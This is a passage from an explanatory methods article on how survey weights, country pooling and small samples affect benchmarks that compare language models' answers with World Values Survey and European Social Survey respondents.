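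Williams and colleagues compared the models with wave 7 respondents on 193 questions. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they applied survey weights when calculating the human shares for each group. They refer to "the survey weight" without naming the variable.

The choice of weight hardly matters for Germans, because nearly all of them come from one national sample, and a weight that is constant within a country cancels out. Latin Americans, however, are people born in any of 13 countries and territories, from Argentina to Venezuela. The World Values Survey has 1,762 respondents in Brazil and 1,000 in Chile. If the survey weight is the national weight and averages 1 in each country, Brazil counts 1.8 times as much as Chile. If the researchers multiplied it by the equal-country weight, the two count the same, and if they multiplied it by the population-size weight, Brazil counts about 11 times as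 much. If, hypothetically, 60% of respondents agreed in Brazil and 40% in Chile, the pooled "survey-weighted" figure could be 53% with the national weight alone, 50% with the equal-country weight or 58% with the population-size weight.

A shift of this size could matter because the two models' distances from the human answers were close. Averaged over the four kinds of group (gender, age, politics and geography), the distance was 0.198 for OpinionGPT and 0.219 for the prompted model. Moving the human share on a yes-or-no question by five points can change either distance by up to 0.05 on that question. The two distances would often change in the same direction, so the ranking might stay the same, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

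Which countries to include is a separate choice. CIP's *Global Representativeness Index* compares the Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, with the population of 17 Latin American countries rather than 13.

Political groups are harder still. Williams and colleagues define liberals as people in any country who place themselves at 1, 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). They acknowledge that the Reddit forums for liberals and conservatives may be aimed more at Americans. Even if the scale meant the same thing everywhere, the make-up of the group would depend on how many people in each country choose those numbers. If country $k$ has weight $c_k$ and a fraction $f_k$ of its people are liberals by this definition, its share of the group is

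$$\frac{c_k f_k}{\sum_j c_j f_j}.$$

Under equal-country weights, a country's liberals have more influence on the combined results for liberals if they make up a larger share of its population. If 30% of people in one country and 10% in another are liberal, the first country's liberals have three times the influence of the second's. To describe the average country's liberals, researchers would have to calculate the share of liberals giving each answer within each country, then average those shares across countries.

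The choice of countries also affects who represents each religion. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with followers of different religions and found it under-aligned with most of them, but appropriately aligned with Jewish respondents. Israel is not among the 66 countries, so those respondents all live elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues also combine the groups within each category and describe each combination as an approximation of the entire survey population. Men and women together cover almost everyone. The geographic groups cover people born in Germany, the United States, the 13 Latin American places and seven Middle Eastern countries, which leaves out China, India and all of sub-Saharan Africa. The political groups omit everyone in the middle of the scale, and the age groups omit people under 30. Weighting cannot make these four combinations represent the same population.

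Hadfield and Konya treat the population as a separate input to their measure of representativeness, so researchers can choose the one that fits their purpose. Benchmarks often leave the population implicit, as Shankar and colleagues do when they refer to "the overall survey public" of their 12 Asian places.

Some checks on weighting test how questions, rather than people, are weighted. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) rates models on their average accuracy and on how equal that accuracy is across countries. It compares counting each of 160 questions equally with counting each of 11 value dimensions equally. The ranking of models by accuracy was nearly the same under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.933. The ranking by equality between countries changed much more, with a correlation of 0.567, even though the weights of respondents and countries stayed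 the same.

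## WorldValuesBench: equal numbers from unequal groups

Researchers can also give equal influence to demographic groups that span countries, such as urban graduates in Africa. WorldValuesBench (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) does this in the small test set it uses to score models. The full dataset keeps the World Values Survey's original mix of respondents. The population a score reflects therefore depends on which part of the dataset a study uses.

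### From interviews to 21 million examples

Zhao and colleagues started from version 5.0 of the survey's wave 7 file, which covers 64 countries and territories but not India. They kept 239 value questions with ordered answers, for example from "very important" to "not at all important", and 42 items about the respondent or the interview, such as country, age and religion. Each example gives a model some of a person's attributes and one value question, and the model has to predict that person's answer. The 93,278 participants yield 21,492,393 examples. About 4% of the possible answers are missing, partly because the researchers removed replies such as "don't know".

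WorldValuesBench then splits the participants at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Each part therefore has roughly the same mix of people as the whole dataset, including its imbalances between and within countries. The paper does not describe any use of survey weights. Because the training and test data include people from the same countries, a trained model is tested on new people from countries it has already seen, which is easier than predicting the values of people from a country it has never seen.

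The test split contains 3.2 million examples, so the team drew a much smaller probe set to limit the cost of running models. They took 36 questions, the first three in each of the survey's 12 categories. They sorted respondents by six continents, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education, which makes 48 groups. Two groups of rural residents of Oceania, those with at most primary education and those with lower secondary education, had too few people. For each question, the team drew five people at random from each of the other 46 groups, which gives $36 \times 46 \times 5 = 8{,}280$ examples.

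### The population behind 230 answers

Each question in the probe set has 230 human answers. The table compares their origins with the United Nations' population estimates for 2025, counting Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean as part of North America.

| Continent | Answers per question | Share of answers | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 40 | 17% | 59% |
| Africa | 40 | 17% | 19% |
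| Europe | 40 | 17% | 9% |
| North America | 40 | 17% | 8% |
| South America | 40 | 17% | 5% |
| Oceania | 30 | 13% | 0.6% |

Africa's share is about right. Asia has less than a third of its proper share, and Oceania has more than 20 times its proper share. All the answers from Oceania come from Australia and New Zealand, the only countries there that took part in wave 7.

People with tertiary education, which here means at least a bachelor's degree, give 60 of the 230 answers, or 26%, not far below the 31% of Americans who had such a degree in the survey's 2017 figures. The world figure must be much lower. In China's 2020 census, only about 15% of people had any college education, even counting courses shorter than a bachelor's degree. The gap is probably widest in Africa, where degrees are rarer still but graduates give a quarter of the region's answers in the probe set. The urban share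 is more realistic. Urban residents give 52% of the answers and make up about 58% of the world's people by national definitions.

Sampling these groups equally also removes the correlations between their characteristics. In most countries city dwellers have more schooling than villagers, but in the probe set a rural Asian is as likely to have a degree as an urban one. The pooled answers therefore don't represent any real population, and correcting only the continent totals would not fix this.

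### The case for equal groups

This mix is a sensible choice for finding out whether a model predicts some groups worse than others. If answers vary equally within groups A and B, with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between their average answers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right),$$

which is smallest, for a fixed total, when the two groups have the same number of people. If the 230 answers followed world population, Oceania would have one or two, too few to test anything. As with countries, averaging the groups' scores equally also prevents the largest groups from deciding the result.

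Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle within one country in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They divided the survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore into 98 overlapping subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and gave each subgroup one example per question regardless of size. The models they tested imitated young, male, Chinese and Christian people better than others. Because most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, an average weighted by population would have made poor results for Malays and Indians harder to see.

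Tan and colleagues used a subgroup's answers to a question only if at least 30 people in it had responded. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of American groups in Pew data, applies the same minimum. WorldValuesBench has five people per group, which is far too few to compare single groups. On a yes-or-no question that divides a group evenly, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five people and nine with 30.

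Small samples also lower a model's score, as with OpinionQA's smaller groups. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) give the formula in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*. If the true share is $p$, the model's share is $q$ and the researcher estimates $p$ from $n$ people, the expected squared gap is

$$(p - q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The last term remains even when the model is exactly right. With five respondents from a group evenly divided between two answers, a perfect model would score an average Wasserstein distance of 0.19. On a long rating scale with evenly spread answers, the average would be about 0.14. Averaging over many questions makes the score more stable but does not remove this penalty.

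A researcher could avoid much of this imprecision by calculating each group's human shares from everyone in the test split, about 300 people per group on average, while still asking the model only five times. This would add little expense, because the main expense is running the model. Some groups would remain small, especially in Oceania. A phrase from *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), which scores models by region and demographic group, suits results of this kind. They are "sample-level diagnostic signals", not conclusions about populations.

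### What weights would restore, and at what price

Post-stratification weights for the 46 groups could make the 230 answers match the world's population shares. If group $g$ has a share $s_g$ of the target population and every group has five people, Kish's formula for the effective sample size becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{5}{\sum_g s_g^2}.$$

With 46 equal shares, the effective sample size is 230. Weighting the answers to correct only the continent totals, using the population shares in the table, lowers it to about 100 and raises the standard error for an answer chosen by half the respondents from 3.3 to 5 percentage points. Each Asian answer then counts more than 70 times as much as one from Oceania.

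Correcting for education as well might reduce the effective sample size only slightly more. It would fall to about 92 if 12% of people on every continent had a degree and the rest were split equally among the other three education levels. The actual reduction would depend on how unevenly the world's people are spread over the 46 groups.

The correction could still be worthwhile. Suppose 30% of people in Asia and 60% elsewhere agree with a statement. Pooled agreement would be 55% without weights and 42% with them. A model's distance could therefore change by up to 0.12, which is more than the loss of precision would normally cause.

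However, weights cannot make up for the missing Indian respondents, because the 40 answers from the rest of Asia would have to represent India's 1.4 billion people too. For claims about the populations that the survey does cover, the probe set is a worse source than the original interviews, where researchers can apply the national and population-size weights to tens of thousands of respondents instead of a few hundred answers.

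### The 2024 scores

Zhao and colleagues tested four models that are now several generations old. They told each model a person's country, residence and education, and asked what that person would answer. In a second test, the model had to assume these details. They rescaled all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the human and model answers to each question.

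| Model | Mean distance without attributes | Mean distance with attributes | Questions below 0.2, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 11.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.16 | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.14 | 75.0% |

A baseline that spreads answers evenly over the options had a mean distance of 0.17, which is better than both small models and close to the two larger ones. The probe set probably helps this baseline, because pooling people from 46 very different groups tends to flatten the distribution of answers, as averaging countries does.

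These results compare all 230 human answers with all 230 model answers, so they lose the main advantage of having equal groups. If a model overstates agreement by 20 points among urban residents and understates it by 20 points among rural residents, the errors almost cancel and the pooled distance is close to zero. The paper also reports urban and rural residents separately, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.1 of the human answers on more questions for urban residents than for rural ones. But the paper gives no scores for the 46 groups, and five people per group would have been too few anyway.

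Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their data represent humanity. They advise users to check the survey for sampling biases and warn that a participant may not be representative of any group they belong to.

### Later uses and the people they describe

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, by Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), reuses the probe set and scores its groups separately. The researchers had the model gpt-oss-20B write 93,312 fictional characters, one for every combination of ten cultural traits such as religiosity and national pride. The model then played each character, chose a continent, residence and education level for it, and answered the 36 questions. The characters fell into 45 of the 46 groups.

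Greco and colleagues report an average alignment score of 0.792 when every group counts equally and 0.809 when they weight each group by the number of fictional characters in it. Of these characters, 43% are in Europe, 27% in North America, 20% in Asia and only 3% in Africa, and 85% have tertiary education. The weighted score therefore reflects the mix of people that gpt-oss-20B tends to invent. In their appendix, Greco and colleagues acknowledge that these weights differ from model to model and recommend the unweighted score as the more direct comparison.

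Weighting the continents by their real populations, and the groups within each continent equally, would give a score between 0.79 and 0.80. The choice of weights matters little because most groups have similar scores and the researchers average scores, not opinions. The unweighted score may be lower partly because some groups contain very few characters. The lowest group score, 0.628 for urban residents of Oceania with at most primary education, comes from a single character.

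Sampling error in the human data may matter more. If the human figures for each group come from the probe set's five people, even a perfect model would score only about 0.81 on evenly divided yes-or-no questions and 0.86 on long scales with evenly spread answers. Much of the shortfall from 1 could then be noise. Greco and colleagues conclude that the characters' answers broadly match those of human demographic groups, but five people are a weak basis for describing a group such as rural Africans with a degree.

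Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by using the full dataset. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, with about 96,000 respondents on 235 questions. They drew 500 respondents per question in their main analysis and also tested how their error estimates changed with 50, 1,000 and 5,000. The estimates were much too conservative with 50 respondents and considerably tighter from 500 upwards. They describe the result as alignment with "human populations" but mention no survey weights, and a larger sample does not correct the mix of people interviewed.

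Other studies change the sample further. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) removes everyone with more than 20% of answers missing, which leaves 88,459 people. This favours respondents who are willing to answer most questions, and it could also remove many people in countries where the survey left out sensitive questions. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original split with its own 10:1 split between training and test data. Its method predicted about 50% of answers correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, but that figure isn't directly comparable with results on the original test split.

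In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 people at random from the test split and measured how well seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions. Telling GPT-5.1 a person's age, education and other characteristics raised the average correlation between its predictions and the person's answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81% of people, the predictions were closer to their demographic group's typical answers than their own answers were, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

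Comparing each prediction with a real person's answers requires no survey weights, but the averages over 1,000 people still depend on who is in the sample. Zhong and colleagues present their results as findings about individual users and do not claim that the sample represents the world.

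## Placing models on the map of national values

Some researchers reduce survey answers to a position on a map before comparing a model with each country. They usually use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which is based on World Values Survey data. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and depends largely on how important religion is. The 2023 version covers 111 societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

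All the countries share the same two axes, which researchers derive from the survey answers. Adding respondents in one country, or changing their weights, can therefore alter the distance between a model and another country.

### From ten questions to two coordinates

Each axis depends mainly on five questions. The horizontal axis uses questions about happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and which national goals matter most. The vertical axis uses questions about the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn. On that last question, independence and determination count as secular-rational answers, while obedience and religious faith count as traditional ones.

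The best-known study of language models on this map is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023; final version 2024). They followed the World Values Survey's own procedure, turning each answer into a number, subtracting the average across all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation. In the data used by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, the question on homosexuality has an average of 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 10 and a standard deviation of 3.21, so an answer of 10 becomes 2.0.

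Tao and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions that capture the most variation in answers. They kept the first two combinations and rotated them with the varimax method, so that each depends strongly on some questions and weakly on the others. These two combinations are the map's axes, and every question has a coefficient on each. To score a respondent on an axis, each standardised answer is multiplied by its coefficient and the results are added. A country's position is the average score of its respondents on each axis, after a fixed rescaling to match the published map.

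A model answers the same ten questions and goes through the same formula. On the horizontal axis, its distance from country $c$ is

$$X_m - X_c = 1.81 \sum_{j=1}^{10} b_j \, \frac{x_{mj} - \bar x_{cj}}{\sigma_j},$$

where $x_{mj}$ is the model's answer to question $j$, $\bar x_{cj}$ the country's average answer, $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation in the pool and $b_j$ the coefficient. The number 1.81 comes from the rescaling, which uses 1.61 for the vertical axis.

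### How the pool moves every point

This formula does not include the pool's averages. If researchers add many religious respondents to the pool, every country and the model shift by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same.

The standard deviations and coefficients do affect distances. If a model answers 8 on homosexuality and a country averages 2, the gap is 1.9 standard deviations in the pool above, but 2.4 in a more uniform pool with a standard deviation of 2.5. The coefficients depend on how answers correlate in the pool, so a different mix of countries can also change the direction of the axes.

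Tao and colleagues pooled 393,536 respondents from 112 countries and territories, interviewed between 2005 and 2022. Their principal component analysis used S017, a national weight that adjusts the mix of people within each country but does not balance countries against each other. By Daryani and colleagues' count, the World Values Survey interviewed 6,079 people in India and 3,000 in Uruguay in that period, so India has about twice Uruguay's influence on the map's axes. Weighting all countries equally would remove this difference. If countries were weighted by population instead, India would have roughly 400 times Uruguay's influence, and the axes would largely describe how Indian and Chinese respondents differ among themselves.

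Researchers can also average the answers within each country first and analyse the averages, which counts every country equally. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) did this with 88 countries in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. This choice affects how much variation the map's two axes appear to explain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's figure that the axes account for 71% of the variation among societies. In the respondent-level analysis by Tao and colleagues, they account for 39%, because people within a country differ in many ways that national averages hide.

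### Five GPT models on the map

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, all now superseded. They first told each model to answer as "an average human being" or a similar person, using up to ten wordings. They then repeated the questions, telling the model to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. The table gives the average distance over 107 countries and territories (106 for GPT-3.5-turbo when the prompt named a country).

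| Model | No country named | Country named | Places where naming the country helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

When no country was named, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the country was named, its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

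Part of the distance comes from comparing single answers with averages. The trust question has two options, coded 1 for "most people can be trusted" and 2 for "you need to be very careful". The average in Daryani and colleagues' pool is 1.72, which no single answer can match. The standard deviation is 0.447, so switching from one option to the other moves a model by 2.2 standard deviations on that question.

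How far a changed answer moves a model on the map depends on the question's coefficient. The two axes together explain 39% of the variation in ten questions, which equals the variation in 3.9 questions, or an average of 1.95 per axis. If an axis depended equally on its five questions, each coefficient would be $1/\sqrt{5 \times 1.95} \approx 0.32$. Changing only the trust answer would then move the model about $2.2 \times 0.32 \times 1.81 \approx 1.3$ map units, more than half of GPT-4o's average distance from a country.

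Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They tested four newer models across 40 countries: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their map has a different scale, so only relative changes are comparable. Naming the country reduced the distance to 29% to 39% of its original value, compared with 65% for GPT-4o in the older study. Newer models probably represent national values more accurately, but the change in method may explain some of the improvement.

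### Where the studies used weights

Tao and colleagues mention the survey weight S017 only for the principal component analysis. They describe the country positions as plain averages of individual scores, first within each survey year and then across years. If their code matches this description, the axes are weighted but the country positions are not, so each position describes the people interviewed. According to Greco and colleagues, the World Values Survey uses weighted averages for its official map.

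Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, followed the same pipeline with five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They describe using survey weights in both the standardisation and the country averages. For this step they cite Tao and colleagues, who may therefore have weighted their averages without saying so.

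| Study | How the axes were formed | Weights described for the axes | Weights described for country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Principal components of individual answers | S017 | None |
| Eren and colleagues | Principal components of individual answers | Survey weights in the standardisation | Survey weights |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Principal components of country averages | None | None |
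| Daryani and colleagues | Equal average of fixed components | None | S017 |

Respondents' weights range from 0.0369 to 17.97 in the wave 5 file, which covers the start of Tao and colleagues' study period, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021). This range alone does not show how far the weights would move any country on the map.

A rough calculation suggests that a typical correction moves a country only slightly on the map. Suppose weighting lowers the share of graduates by eight percentage points, as it did in the American sample of 2017, and graduates are half a standard deviation closer to the self-expression end on all five horizontal questions. Each national average then moves by 0.04 standard deviations, and with the coefficient of 0.32 the country moves about 0.12 map units to the left. This would hardly affect GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan, but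 it could easily change which country is nearest to GPT-4o, which was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra.

Averaging over survey years is also a form of weighting. GESIS counts 156,658 respondents in the joint data for 2017–2022, so roughly 60% of the respondents in Tao and colleagues' pool answered earlier. A country surveyed in 2006, 2012 and 2018 gets a position centred on 2012. In its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the World Values Survey describes countries' relative positions as remarkably stable, but also says that populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated. An average over the whole period makes a model with up-to-date knowledge look too Western for countries that have moved in this direction.

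Eren and colleagues also used the map to improve the models' answers. They used a program called DSPy to rewrite the instructions so that the models landed closer, on average, to the points for a set of countries, then tested the result on other countries. For Llama 4, the best version had an average distance of 0.82, compared with 2.01 for a simple instruction to answer as a citizen of the country. In this kind of optimisation, any error in the country points becomes part of the target.

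### Countries lost to missing questions

Tao and colleagues started with 112 countries and territories but could not place Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan or Uzbekistan on the map, because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. All five have Muslim majorities. Their respondents could still influence the axes, and therefore where other countries appear, because the team calculated each correlation from everyone who had answered both questions.

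Leaving out the five countries has a modest direct effect on the average. If GPT-4o were 4 units from each of them, as it is from Jordan and Libya, its average distance would rise from 2.42 to 2.49. But Egypt alone has about 100 million people, so the omission matters more for any claim about the share of people than for the average.

Missing answers can also change the position of a country that stays on the map. If respondents need all ten answers to get a score, as the loss of the five countries suggests, anyone who declined to answer the question about homosexuality drops out of the national average. These people may well hold different views from those who answered. The S017 weights correct the mix of everyone interviewed, so they may not correct the mix of respondents who remain.

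Nguyen and Ahmad required complete data on all ten questions, which left 88 countries. They attribute the difference from 107 mainly to missing questions in several European countries. Daryani and colleagues rejected such a rule because the gaps in their data were concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Excluding those countries would have selected the sample partly by the values under study.

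The researchers left out a question for a country if half or more of its respondents had no answer in any of its survey waves. Their version counts the questions on children's qualities as four separate components, for a total of 13. China and Egypt each kept ten, and Iraq kept only eight. China lost the importance of God, religious faith as a quality for children, and petitions, while Egypt lost the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. The researchers scored the models on the same reduced set for each country. This makes it fair to compare the models with Egypt, but Egypt's position no longer means quite the same as Germany's.

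### Shares of countries and shares of people

Tao and colleagues describe the World Values Survey as covering 120 countries and territories that represent over 90% of the world's population. The 90% figure is for all of the survey's participating countries and territories, but their results cover 107 places, some of them only through the European Values Study. The figure also includes every resident of a participating country, even those the sampling frame missed. The average distances in the results weight every country equally, regardless of population.

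The finding that naming the country helps in 71–81% of cases is also a count of countries. To find the share of people who live in countries where it helped, a researcher would have to weight by population:

$$\frac{\sum_c N_c \, \mathbf{1}[d_c^{\text{named}} < d_c^{\text{unnamed}}]}{\sum_c N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the population of country $c$ and $d_c$ the model's distance from it.

Naming the country helped GPT-4o in 76 of 107 places (71%) and failed to help in the other 31. The distance grew most for Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan, which together have about half a percent of the world's population. The share of people living in places where it helped is far above 71% if the remaining 26 places are similarly small, but below 65% if they include both China and India. Tao and colleagues provide the distances for every country in their supplementary data, so this share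 would be easy to calculate.

Even this figure would not be the share of people whose own values the model matched better. If half of a country's people are at −1 on the horizontal axis and half are at 3, the national average is 1. Suppose a model at 3 moves to 1 when the prompt names the country. Its distance from the average falls from 2 to 0, but it moves closer to only half the population and away from the rest. To count the people it moved closer to, researchers would have to compare both of the model's positions with every respondent's score, then combine the results using the national and population-size weights.

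### Prompt tone and the effect of weights

Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, would not answer on national pride. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half of the map.

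Nguyen and Ahmad therefore doubt that the training text explains the Western lean. Tao and colleagues had suggested English-language prompts as another possible cause, which Nguyen and Ahmad cannot rule out because they also asked every question in English.

The researchers asked the questions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten wordings of each. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. The combative tone moved the models an average of 0.51 units towards secular-rational values. Large shifts are unsurprising when models give single answers, because one changed reply on a question with few options can move a model a long way.

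These units probably differ from those of Tao and colleagues. National averages vary less than individual answers, so standardising by the spread of national averages puts a model's extreme answers further from the mean. If the averages for homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.6, an answer of 10 would be four standard deviations above the mean instead of two. Nguyen and Ahmad nevertheless used the same rescaling numbers. Their reference point for the older study is also unclear, because they describe it once as the average position of the GPT models and once as GPT-4o's position. Their comparison with countries on their own map is safer. They find that tone can move a model about as far on that map as the distance between actual countries.

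Comparing answers to a single question avoids the problem of units. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 points across prompts. This is 0.38 of the standard deviation among respondents, nearly ten times the shift of 0.04 in the weighting example. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about the weights by comparing a weighted study with an unweighted one that used different prompts.

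A researcher can avoid this noise by keeping the model's answers fixed and recalculating only the human survey results. They would first weight the country averages without changing the axes, then recalculate the axes as well. This would separate the effect of correcting each national sample from the effect of changing the pool. None of the four studies describes such a comparison in its methods.

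Prompt tone could still affect whether weighting makes a model look better or worse. If weighting moves a country to the left, the distance grows for a model on its right and shrinks for a model on its left. A moderate change of tone would not change the result for Jordan, which was far from GPT-4o, but it could reverse the result for Finland, which was close. The recalculation would therefore need to cover several tones to show whether weighting increases or reduces a model's measured bias.

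## Changing the weights in European evaluations

Studies of language models rarely report results both with and without survey weights, but work using the European Social Survey provides some evidence on the difference. Two evaluations from 2026 compare models with respondents to the survey's eleventh round. One applies weights in its main analysis, while the other omits them and then repeats part of the analysis with them. Survey researchers have also published weighted and unweighted averages for individual questions from an earlier round.

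### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Maria-Louisa Wightman, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, covers all 50,116 respondents in the Round 11 file, who come from 29 European countries and Israel. The ten models are from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept the most common answer. Most results use the 45 survey items that every model answered at least once.

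Most of the benchmarks described so far compare a model with the spread of answers in a country or group. Wightman and colleagues compare it with one person at a time. On each question, the alignment score is

$$1 - \frac{|x - y|}{K}.$$

Here $x$ is the person's answer, $y$ is the model's answer and $K$ is the number of answer options. A person's score is the average over all questions, and a group's score is the average over its members.

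A model that gives one answer per question cannot match a divided public. If half the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, any answer the model gives scores 0.6. Overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest scores, and both tend to answer near the middle of the scale, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model shares people's values. The researchers focus on differences between groups, averaged over the ten models.

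| Groups compared | Difference in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People living comfortably on their income and those finding it very difficult | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. Religious people had lower scores than non-religious people. The researchers suggest that questions about gender equality and gay and lesbian rights may explain part of these patterns, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

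### Which Europeans the averages describe

Wightman and colleagues use the post-stratification weight, pspwght, "where possible". Their regressions explicitly use the weights, but their formula for a group's score is a plain average over people and does not show where the weights enter. They reject population-size weights to keep respondents in large countries from driving the results.

The European Social Survey warns that pooled figures may overrepresent small countries if they are not weighted by population size. Its default weight, anweight, includes population size.

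This disagreement does not affect comparisons between countries, for which Kaminska also accepts pspwght. The population-size weight cancels out of a national average, so Sweden is 0.090 ahead of Bulgaria with or without it. Changing the country weights moves the European average, but that shifts every country's distance from it by the same amount.

The choice between pspwght and anweight affects any group that spans several countries. If only the Swedish and Bulgarian samples are pooled, pspwght gives Sweden 35% of the influence, because Sweden has 1,230 respondents and Bulgaria has 2,239. The pooled score is then 0.032 above Bulgaria's. Anweight would give Sweden about 61%, because Sweden has about 1.6 times as many people aged 15 or over, and the pooled score would be 0.055 above Bulgaria's. The 0.023 difference between the two pooled scores is more than twice the gap between women and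 men.

Using pspwght also does not treat countries equally. Italy, with 2,865 respondents, counts about four times as much as Cyprus, with 685, and Greece counts more than Germany. The score for Eastern Orthodox Christians therefore depends partly on how many interviews each country conducted. Keeping large populations from dominating was a good aim, but equal-country weights would have served it better.

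### Giving every country the same mix of people

Wightman and colleagues also carried out a separate reweighting to answer a different question. Swedes might have higher scores than Bulgarians simply because Sweden has more graduates or fewer religious people. To test this, the researchers reweighted each national sample to resemble the pooled European sample in age, education, income, religion and other characteristics. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, gives respondent $p$ the weight

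$$w_p = \text{pspwght}_p \times \frac{1}{\hat P(C = c_p \mid X_p)},$$

where $X_p$ is the person's characteristics, $c_p$ the person's country, and $\hat P$ the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics lives there. People who are unusual for their country get large weights.

Suppose two countries have samples of the same size, and 30% of respondents are religious in the first and 70% in the second. A religious respondent then has a 0.3 probability of being from the first country, and a non-religious one a 0.7 probability. In the first country, religious people get a weight of 1/0.3 and the others 1/0.7. Each group then makes up half of the weighted sample, as it does in the two samples combined. If religion alone caused the difference between the countries' scores, weighting both samples this way would remove it.

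In the real data, the differences hardly shrank. The next table shows the standard deviation of the country averages for the models with the largest and smallest proportional changes, and for the model with the largest initial spread.

| Model | Before reweighting | After reweighting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | −15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | −7% |
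| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | −1% |

For six of the ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. Wightman and colleagues conclude that social composition, as they measured it, does not explain the differences between countries.

The evidence is weaker for religion, because the reweighted samples still differed noticeably in religious denomination, the characteristic with the largest gap in scores. Some countries' scores also changed. Israel's rose from about 0.02 below the European average to roughly equal to it when the researchers capped the extreme weights of respondents who were very unusual for their country, but it stayed closer to its original position when they dropped those respondents instead.

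This exercise offers only an indirect clue to what would happen if the researchers dropped pspwght, because it gives countries such as Sweden the average European mix of religions and incomes, which does not match their real populations. The new weights can multiply a person's influence by up to 100, whereas the survey caps pspwght at about 4. If such a strong reweighting leaves the spread of countries almost unchanged, dropping pspwght probably would too, although individual countries could still move.

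### Synthetic respondents with and without weights

Suchecki and Florès (2026) give results both ways in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They study synthetic respondents, which are language models told to answer a survey as a particular person. They drew 14,000 people from the Round 11 file, 500 in each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each person, including country, age, health and answers to 21 questions about personal values. Each model then answered 15 attitude questions in each person's place.

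The main statistic is $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that these 31 traits predict. The traits predict about a fifth of the variation in people's answers and about 70% in the models' answers, so the models give far more typical answers than the people they imitate. A second statistic, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of independent patterns in the answers to the 15 questions.

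| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$, unweighted | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| $R^2$, weighted | 0.179 | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Participation ratio, unweighted | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Participation ratio, weighted | 9.85 | 5.14 | 5.38 |

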